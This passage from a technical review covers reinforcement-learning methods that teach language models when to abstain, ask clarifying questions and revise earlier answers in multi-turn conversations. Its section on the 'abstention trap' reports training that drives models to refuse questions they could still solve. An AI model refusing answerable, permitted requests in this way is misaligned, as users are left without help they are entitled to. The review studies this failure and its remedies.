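The paper's "LiC score", for "lost in conversation", is the sharded score as a percentage of the single-message score, so 100 would mean no loss. Averaged over the four tasks, it rose from 62.6 to 75.1. The share of unsolvable conversations in which the model abstained rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The large gain on database queries suggests that the training taught more than mathematics and programming, although performance on "Actions" barely improved.

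Training Qwen3-8B to imitate examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro did not achieve the same result. The model abstained in 49.0% of unsolvable conversations, but its LiC score stayed at 62.7, so it had learned to abstain more often without getting better at using the later messages.

The clearest evidence about the abstention reward comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which Li and colleagues trained with different shares of unsolvable conversations.

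| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | LiC score | Abstained when unsolvable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| No unsolvable conversations | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When the training data included no unsolvable conversations, training on whole conversations raised the LiC score but made the model abstain less. In principle, the final reward should discourage early guesses that lead to wrong final answers. In this experiment, either that indirect pressure was too weak or the model learned to recover from early guesses instead of avoiding them.

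A 10% share of unsolvable conversations gave the best balance. At 50%, the model abstained in nearly all unsolvable conversations but lost most of its ability to finish solvable ones. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems. The result is also consistent with the threshold above, since a model that only partly recognises a complete problem does better by abstaining when half the conversations are unsolvable.

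The pace of the curriculum also mattered. Requiring 90% of the first average instead of 80% gave similar scores but took 470 steps instead of 90 to reach the final stage. Requiring only 60% cut the LiC score to 40.9, below the 63.2 the model reached with no curriculum. This is surprising because both versions end with the same randomised stage, and it suggests that the results are sensitive to details of the training run.

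### How models learn to refuse everything

ICPO and RLAAR make incomplete training problems by removing information from complete ones, so every problem can be labeled complete or incomplete. They can therefore reward abstention only on incomplete problems. Many other methods have no such labels and give every abstention the same score, typically 0, compared with 1 for a correct answer and $-1$ for an error.

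*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that arises under that rule. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only errors and abstentions. If three replies are wrong and one abstains, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of $+1.73$ and each error $-0.58$. The model therefore learns to abstain before it finds the correct answers it could have reached with more training.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why a model that stops answering may not recover. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers. In their model of training, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model close to the reference model it started from,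 but the penalty's effect weakens as the model stops answering.

The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The proofs assume that answering everything loses points on average and that the decision to answer depends on a limited signal shared by all prompts. They don't fully cover an ordinary language model, so that part of the argument relies on the experiments.

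GRPO can also remove the effect of the size of the penalty a developer chooses for wrong answers. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong reply's advantage is $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$ whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A single correct reply among seven abstentions gets $+2.65$. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if the developer set a penalty of 4.5 so that the model would answer only when it is right more than 82% of the time.

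Models differ in how easily they collapse into always abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several abstention rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question, whereas Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the model said "I don't know" so rarely that there was almost nothing to reinforce.

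Some methods adjust the reward to prevent both outcomes. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates how often a model can answer each question correctly and gives a larger reward for abstaining on the ones it usually gets wrong. If the model starts refusing too much, this reward shrinks and can become a penalty. Che and colleagues instead have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and they reward accurate reports. They use a threshold to withhold answers only after training, so the model can't learn to abstain too often.

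### What an abstention doesn't obtain

Those methods mostly concern factual questions, where a conversation can reasonably end with the model abstaining. But a traveller who is told "I can't book this without more information" still needs a train, and she may reply with her seat preference when the model needed the date. A bare refusal takes as much of her time as a question about the date and is less likely to get the information the model needs.

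This difference doesn't show in RLAAR's training conversations, because the next shard arrives whatever the model writes. In an example from the paper, a user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. The trained model abstains and lists what it would need to know, including how many plants Steve wants and how many vines each plant requires, neither of which the problem uses. The answer depends on how many tomatoes Steve and his girlfriend eat and how many a vine produces. The user supplies those facts over the next messages anyway, and the model correctly answers 21. A real user who tried to answer the model's list might never have supplied them.

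Checking for fixed wording makes abstention easy to reward, but it can also deny reward to better replies. Shi and colleagues accept only the exact words "I don't know" as a final answer. Some of their altered problems contain impossible conditions, and a model that pointed out the conflict and asked which condition to drop would earn nothing unless it added the phrase. RLAAR similarly searches for a single word.

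ICPO gives clarifying questions and refusals the same reward. Once all eight sampled replies to an incomplete problem avoid answering, the model can't learn from that reward to ask about the missing condition rather than refuse.

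## Learning when to ask and what to ask

Suppose the traveller writes "Book it for next Friday" and the model asks whether she would like a window seat. The model was right to ask a question, but her answer won't settle which Friday to book. If she had written "Friday the 18th", asking "Which Friday do you mean?" would waste her time. A model therefore needs to learn both whether to ask and how to choose a question whose answer changes the outcome. ICPO's reward covers only the decision to ask.

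Prompting doesn't reliably get a model to ask at the right time or to ask the right question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, about 16% of which are ambiguous. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones. When the prompt made it ask every time, its answers overlapped less with the correct answers (0.177) than when it always answered directly (0.312).

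### Judging a question by what follows it

Zhang and colleagues, who suspected that annotators undervalue clarifying questions, score each reply by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted. They start from factual queries to which human annotators gave several different answers, and treat each answer as the one a particular simulated user wants. If the reply is a question, each user responds and a model then answers each of them before the question is scored. When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

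Suppose ten travellers each write "Book it for next Friday", and six mean the 18th while four mean the 11th. Booking the 18th for everyone scores 0.6. Asking "The 11th or the 18th?" scores 1.0, provided the model uses the replies. Asking about window seats doesn't reveal the date, so it scores 0.6 and loses the tie to booking without asking. The tie rule therefore discourages useless questions without a separate penalty for asking.

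The scores determine the preferred reply in each pair. The researchers then train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. The table shows how well the models' answers matched those the users wanted, measured by F1 on 1,960 test queries.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
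|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preference labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, future-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in the labels, so choosing questions by looking ahead raised scores by four to six points. But Llama 2's score also rose on unambiguous queries, from 31.0 to 38.3, although those users had nothing to clarify. Some of the gain may come from questions that draw hints from the simulated user, which has access to the target answer. The researchers discard responses that state this answer outright, but the remaining responses can still contain hints.

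The last row shows that the models learned little about when to ask. Llama 2 asked a question for about 56% of queries. When the researchers kept that share but picked the queries at random, its score fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. Its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

These labels look one exchange ahead. Wu and colleagues, whose method CollabLLM estimates a reply's value by simulating the conversation after it, look further and count more than correctness. Their reward for a whole conversation is approximately

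$$R(\tau, g) \approx R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda N, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the user's goal, $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's score, between 0 and 1, for how engaging the conversation was. A question therefore lowers the reward roughly in proportion to the tokens it adds to the conversation, and a long, wrong answer that the user has to correct lowers it more.

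In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words with the NLTK library. One reply immediately provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rates only the immediate reply for helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies score zero for correctness, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the conversation is simulated for two or three more turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to a program that passes every test.

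Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO on fresh simulations.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the intended article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
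| Correct answers in mathematics (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Tokens per mathematics conversation (thousands) | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |
| Interactivity in document writing (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% gain in task performance is the average relative improvement over the prompted model on the first three rows. The absolute gains are small. The four extra points in mathematics amount to eight of the 200 problems. Interactivity rose much more, which is unsurprising because the reward includes a language model's rating of it.

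Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model only on programming, then tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The tendency to ask transferred better than the ability to tell when clarification was needed.

### Rewarding the information in the user's reply

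CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, has a separate reward for each skill. The name refers to *counterfactual information gain*, which measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ twice, once with the user's reply $u$ in the history and once with the reply removed:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, q, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, q).$$

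Here $h$ is the earlier history and $q$ is the question. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 gives the same reward, because the gain depends only on the ratio. A reply that doesn't change the probability gives zero reward. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the gain is $-0.69$, but CIGAsk limits gains to between $-0.5$ and 2, so the reward is $-0.15$.

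The second reward depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous query, the model gains 0.3 if it asks at least one question and loses 0.3 if it asks none. On a clear query, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly.

In one PACIFIC query, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists one for 2018 and one for 2019. The trained model asks which period the user means, hears "as of December 31, 2019", and correctly answers 73,260. A model that was only prompted to ask says "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. Suppose that training samples five conversations for this query, and that a correct final answer earns 1:

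| Conversation | Answer reward and bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, answers correctly | $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$ | $+1.57$ |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | $0 + 0.3 = 0.3$ | $-0.07$ |
| Guesses correctly | $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ | $+0.59$ |
| Guesses wrongly (two conversations) | $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$ | $-1.05$ each |

Without the information gain, the vague question scores much higher than a wrong guess. CIGAsk compares the gains of the questions in the group separately and adds the result at the question itself. With two questions, the one with the higher gain gets $+1$ and the other gets $-1$, however small the difference. The question about the period rises to $+2.57$ and the vague one falls to $-1.07$, about level with a wrong guess. If only one of the five conversations contains a question, there is no other question to compare it with, so it gets no adjustment. Information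 gain therefore ranks questions against each other, while the bonus determines how often the model asks.

Li and colleagues' experiments fit this division. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without each part and tested it on PACIFIC:

| Training | Answer score | Answer score after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
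| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

Because clear queries are far more common than ambiguous ones, a model that asks about 26% of the clear ones would ask mostly unnecessary questions. Out of 100 queries with PACIFIC's share of ambiguity, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making about three in five of its questions unnecessary. The same recipe worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of the ambiguous queries and only 3% of the clear ones.

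The frozen copy also seems to matter, because the answer score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, below the 0.736 reached with no bonus. But each result comes from a single training run, and some of the differences may be noise. The method also relies on ambiguity labels, which ordinary chat logs don't have, and on a simulated user that answers accurately.

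Two other methods have simpler training setups. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces ACT, which builds preference pairs from conversations where it is already known whether the model should ask or answer. In each pair, the preferred reply makes the right choice and the losing reply makes the wrong one. During training, the model also writes its own replies. If a reply makes the wrong choice, it becomes the new losing example. If it makes the right choice, a simulation checks whether the conversation ends well. Chen, Sun and colleagues call this "quasi-online" because the starting data are fixed but the model's own replies keep changing the pairs. With 50 training conversations, ACT scored 57.2 on PACIFIC answers that followed a clarifying question, compared with 43.5 for imitation and 35.6 for ordinary DPO.

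*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO but doesn't reward task success. A simple rule checks that the model marks its reasoning and its question correctly, and a language model grades the question for qualities such as relevance and precision. On booking tasks from MultiWOZ, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4 at 44.1%. A judge can evidently give useful feedback on a question without seeing its consequences. However, Acikgoz and colleagues also built their training conversations from MultiWOZ dialogues, so familiarity with these tasks may explain part of the gain.

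### Knowing when to stop

After one useful answer, the model has to decide whether to ask another question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study this decision in a simulated shop. A customer mentions an item, such as a jacket, and the model sees a list of the items she could mean. It may ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price and position, and a scripted customer answers truthfully. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. For every episode, the researchers calculate how many well-chosen questions it takes to identify the item.

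If two jackets remain after the first question, guessing gives an average reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$ under these rules. Asking a second question that separates them gives $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. By the break-even calculation given earlier, the model should clearly ask again.

The table shows how often each method stopped after exactly the right number of questions. All the methods use Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures for GRPO and BACE are averages over five training runs.

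| Questions needed | Test episodes | Supervised training | GRPO | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 184 | 89.1% | 70.2% | 85.3% |
| 3 or more | 48 | 66.7% | 35.0% | 83.3% |

GRPO's average on two-question episodes is low mainly because of one run. After about 8,000 training episodes, that run stopped asking second questions and ended up answering after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. The other runs kept asking second questions, but every GRPO run did worse than supervised training on episodes that needed three or more questions.

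This comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general than it seems. The supervised model learned from a program that knew the right item and chose the best question at each step. Its training data also included 18,600 constructed episodes, most of which needed two or three questions. GRPO started from this supervised model but trained only on the original episodes, fewer than a tenth of which needed more than one question. Over about 11,000 episodes, GRPO updated the weights only 38 to 66 times, because groups with identical rewards produce no update. Each update also gave useful and redundant questions in the same conversation the same advantage.

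BACE, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, completely separates deciding when to ask from deciding what to ask. The supervised model stays frozen and proposes one question and one answer at every turn. A small trained component then picks between them, using a record of which items the customer's answers have ruled out. BACE learned this choice from rewards alone, and its average reward of 0.940 is about the same as the supervised model's 0.938. But in over 99% of its decisions it followed a rule that a programmer could have written by hand: ask while more than one item is possible. That rule requires a complete list of candidates, which is available in few real conversations.

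Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, drop the list. They start with detailed descriptions of photographs, divide each into separate details, hide between 1 and 15 of them, and turn the rest into a short request for an image. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes a new one. If $k$ details are missing, the reward is the share of them that the new description contains:

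$$u = \frac{\text{hidden details recovered}}{k}.$$

During training, the model may ask exactly $k$ questions but doesn't know $k$. A patient user answers them all, while an impatient user may stop at any point. The probability that an impatient user stops by question $b$ out of a budget of $B$ is $(b/B)^{1.5}$. With a budget of ten, an impatient user has about a 35% chance of answering five questions or fewer.

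With $k$ questions and a patient user, the original Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, and a version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the original recovered 14.8% and the trained version 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess what people usually want.

Training with impatient users didn't help the model handle them. Given $k$ questions and an impatient user, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

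In a further test, the models decided when to stop, with a limit of $2k$ questions. Both trained models asked fewer questions than there were missing details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. This is consistent with their training, in which they always had to use their full allowance unless the user stopped them, so the reward trained them to choose questions but not to decide when to stop.

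### The cost of excess questions

A model can also ask for missing information that the user doesn't have. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compares questions that users can and can't answer, and builds the findings into the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model. CLARITI reads an incomplete bug report and asks one round of questions, and then a separate coding agent tries to fix the bug.

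CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which a language model assigns in order:

1. Does the report leave the question unanswered?
2. Is the question specific to this report?
3. Would the person who reported the fault know the answer?
4. Does the question seek a type of information that tends to help the agent, such as an error message?

A set of questions that scores too low at one stage earns nothing for that stage or the later ones. The order matters because a question the report already answers is easy for the user to answer, so it would otherwise score well at the third stage.

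The researchers tested the model on 250 reports from which they had removed information, with GPT-5 answering as the user.

| Who asks | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the third score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the fourth score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

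CLARITI recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. It led GPT-5 by only three faults, so the better evidence for CLARITI is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Its choice of topics seems to explain much of this efficiency, since 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

One report describes unwanted spaces in PDF output. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, but the user didn't know. For another report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

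Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the ablations that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. Their measurements support this only weakly. Without the third score, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, yet nearly all the benefit disappeared. About 34% of GPT-5 Nano's questions were also answerable, and they raised the success rate by seven points. Either something else changed in the training run without the third score, or the automatic judgement of answerability does not capture what makes a question useful to the agent.

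### Whether users mind being questioned

Two of the studies tested their models on people, and the results suggest that people dislike being questioned mainly when the questions are repetitive or unnecessary. A common objection to this training, that people would rather correct a quick answer than be questioned, may therefore apply mainly to such questions.

Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants gave 57% of the documents written with CollabLLM a score of at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one, so writing with the prompted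 model took about 6% longer than with the original.

The participants' comments help explain the times. One complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Another disliked the original model because it agreed with everything, and a participant who used CollabLLM complained of having to repeat information. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of both questioning models rose over the conversation.

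Pranav and colleagues measured the burden more closely. In their preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph by describing it to an image generator. Each person completed three rounds with the original model and three with the trained one. The assistant kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or it had asked 15.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
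|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words read and written in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

People finished sooner with the trained model, and their descriptions and images came closer to the original photograph. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The researchers suggest that people stopped earlier because they had already conveyed what mattered, but some may have stopped because the long questions tired them. The reported results don't include a measure of satisfaction or mental effort that could distinguish between these explanations.

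Both studies paid people to do creative work, where a question can help them discover what they want. Wu and colleagues also required at least eight turns, so participants who wanted one quick draft couldn't stop once they had it. Neither study tested urgent tasks, and a traveller with a train to catch may have less patience for questions.

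## Revising earlier answers after new or conflicting information

Even if the model asks good questions, the traveller may change her mind after it has answered, or give a wrong time and correct it later. The model then has to abandon something it has already written, and models often fail to do this. In a conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a user wants the total cost of John's physical therapy and reveals the facts one at a time. Before the user gives the price, the model assumes that insurance covers 80% of the cost, though the user never mentioned insurance. John attended two-hour sessions twice a week for six weeks, and in the last message the user gives the price as $125 an hour. The model correctly multiplies 24 hours by $125 to get $3,000, but then deducts the 80% it had assumed insurance would cover and answers $600.

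Chen and colleagues use the term *contextual inertia* for a model's tendency to keep to its earlier reasoning after new information has undercut it. To see how this differs from forgetting, suppose a traveller with an 80-euro limit moves her trip from Friday to Saturday. A model that then offers a 95-euro train has forgotten the limit, which still applies. Offering another Friday train would be inertia, because the model would still be using the old date. Repeating the earlier conversation may fix the forgetting, but it may also strengthen the inertia.

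The two faults also develop differently. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) studied programming conversations in which the user withdraws a requirement, and found that an 8-billion-parameter model often kept following it. This happened as soon as the user withdrew the requirement and did not depend on a long conversation, whereas forgetting should get worse as a conversation grows. It became much more common when more requirements were in force. In the maze experiments of *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents similarly copied their own earlier moves as if these were examples to follow, however bad the moves were.

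### Repeating an answer after "try again"

In the simplest case, the user says only that the answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, compared published models before and after single-turn RL. They counted how many of each model's answers over several turns were "effective", meaning that the model had not already given them.

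| Training method | Model size (parameters) | Effective answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. The share fell in every case, but the models differ in size, so the table can't show which method lowered it most. Liu and colleagues also trained their own model with single-turn RL. On about 70% of the questions it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

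They explain this by the way single-turn RL concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, two independent attempts agree with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ \ge\ e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the answers. A model that chooses evenly among four answers repeats itself 25% of the time. If training raises one answer to 85% and leaves 5% for each of the others, the figure is $0.85^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2$, or 73%. This calculation assumes that the model ignores its failed attempts. It therefore shows that repetition can rise even if training leaves the model's use of feedback unchanged.

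The proposed remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), turns ordinary mathematics problems into conversations. After a wrong answer, the training program adds "Try again" and the model gets another turn. The episode ends with a correct answer or when the attempts run out. Two additions to the reward discourage careless guessing. A correct answer on attempt $n$ earns $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma = 0.5$, and repetition costs

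$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $E$ the number of different answers among them. Take the complete snowball problem, whose answer is 5 hours, and let $\lambda$ be 0.3. Answering 5 at once earns 0.5. The sequence 3, 4.2, 5 earns 0.125, while 3, 3, 5 earns only $0.125 - 0.1 = 0.025$.

The next table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five attempts. Both trained versions learned from the same mathematics problems.

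| Test | Before training | Single-turn RL | UFO, up to five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training problems | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.0 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 7.8 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |

The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it appears that revision carries over to other subjects. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer is certain to find the right one within four attempts, whatever it knows. The gains on TheoremQA and HotpotQA are harder to explain by elimination. Training and testing with "try again" as the feedback, rather than a blank message, raised peak success by over 8%.

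In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) found a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After multi-attempt training, a second attempt raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, compared with 42.3% to 43.2% after single-turn RL.

Both studies ask the model to try again only after a wrong answer, so changing the answer is always right during training. Real users also question correct answers, and neither study tests whether the trained models would keep those answers. SCoRe, an earlier method, has the opposite problem. Chung and colleagues note that because it doesn't tell the model whether its first attempt was right, the model has a strong incentive to copy that attempt.

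### RLSTA: using the complete prompt as an anchor

A correction such as "Saturday, not Friday" tells the model what to change as well as that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues train models on this kind of message with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors, or RLSTA. They distinguish two kinds of conversation:

- **Added information:** the user starts with the aim and supplies one fact per message, as in the sharded benchmark.
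- **Corrected information:** the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. Jay's first message might say that he makes 30 snowballs an hour and wants 90, and later messages would change these to 20 and 60.

Abstaining can help when a later turn adds missing information. A request with wrong values, however, looks complete, so the model has good reason to answer it and must revise its answer once the values are corrected.

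The models can usually still solve such problems, but less reliably than with the complete prompt. With one attempt per conversation, accuracy was on average over 20% lower when information was added and about 10% lower when it was corrected. When a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the drops shrank to less than 7% for added information and about 2% for corrections.

RLSTA uses that remaining ability in two ways. First, it selects training conversations. Let $x_{\text{full}}$ be all the user's correct information in one message, $h$ the conversation up to the last message, and $V(y)$ a check that returns 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise. RLSTA keeps a conversation only if

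$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{full}})}[V(y)] \ >\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}[V(y)],$$

meaning that the model does better with the single message. Starting from 800 GSM8K problems, the researchers kept 400 conversations with added information and 100 with corrections for each Qwen model.

Second, RLSTA rewards replies that resemble what the model would write with everything in one message. For a reply of $|y|$ tokens, this anchor reward is

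$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, y_{<t})\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

A frozen copy of the original model reads the complete request and assigns a probability to each token of the reply, and $R_s$ is the geometric mean of these probabilities. The model gives "Insurance covers 80%" a very low probability when the request doesn't mention insurance. If five tokens of a 200-token reply have a probability of 0.001 and the rest have 0.9, $R_s$ falls from 0.90 to about 0.76.

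The total reward is $V + R_s/G$, where $G$ is the number of replies in the GRPO group, here eight. Dividing by $G$ keeps the anchor small enough that a correct reply always gets a positive advantage if any other reply in the group is wrong. The anchor matters most when every reply is wrong. The model learns nothing from such a group under ordinary GRPO, but under RLSTA the anchor scores still differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences. For example, in a group of four wrong replies with anchor scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the first gets an advantage of $+1.73$ and the others get $-0.58$ each, the same advantages they would get if the first reply were correct and the others wrong.

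RLSTA trains only on the last turn, so it doesn't discourage the earlier reply that invented the insurance. The stored conversations came from Qwen2.5-3B, even when the researchers trained a different model on them.

The table compares RLSTA with plain GRPO on the same conversations. It shows accuracy in mathematics (%), averaged over eight simulations of each problem.

| Model | Information | Before training | GRPO | RLSTA |
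|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Added | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| | Corrected | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Added | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| | Corrected | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Added | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| | Corrected | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Added | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| | Corrected | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Plain GRPO produced between half and three quarters of RLSTA's gain when information was added. On corrections, where inertia should matter most, RLSTA's anchor added only one or two points on three models, and plain GRPO scored slightly higher on the fourth. Most of the benefit therefore comes from practising on conversations that had gone wrong, with a reward for the correct answer.

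Part of the anchor's advantage may come from a lenient check during training. To save money, the researchers counted a reply as correct if the right answer was among its last four numbers. The mistaken reply about John's therapy ends with "0.2 times 3000 = 600" and then repeats 600, so it would pass. Plain GRPO would reward that reply in full, while the anchor would at least penalize the sentence about insurance. The final tests extracted the answer properly.

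The training carried over to conversations that mix additions and corrections. When the user gave a series of wrong facts and then corrected them all, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 79.4%. When each correction immediately followed its error, accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 60.0%. Accuracy on complete problems hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLSTA kept 74% of single-prompt performance, close to the 76% reported for the abstention method RLAAR, although RLAAR also trained on programming.

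Chen and colleagues also tried the anchor without the correctness reward and got results close to full RLSTA. They suggest that the method could work where no automatic check exists, but the filter that selected the conversations uses such a check. With neither the filter nor the correctness reward, performance fell to about the level of plain GRPO on unfiltered conversations.

### What happens when the earlier replies are removed

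The argument for RLSTA depends on a claim that 70% to 90% of errors in these conversations come from earlier replies. To get this figure, Chen and colleagues took problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time in a single prompt, collected its wrong final answers, and had GPT-4o sort them by cause. The possible causes were an error in an earlier reply, an earlier reply that was reasonable at the time but misleading later, and a new mistake in the last turn. These labels depend on GPT-4o's reading of the transcript, and an earlier error may reappear in a final answer even if the model would have failed without it.

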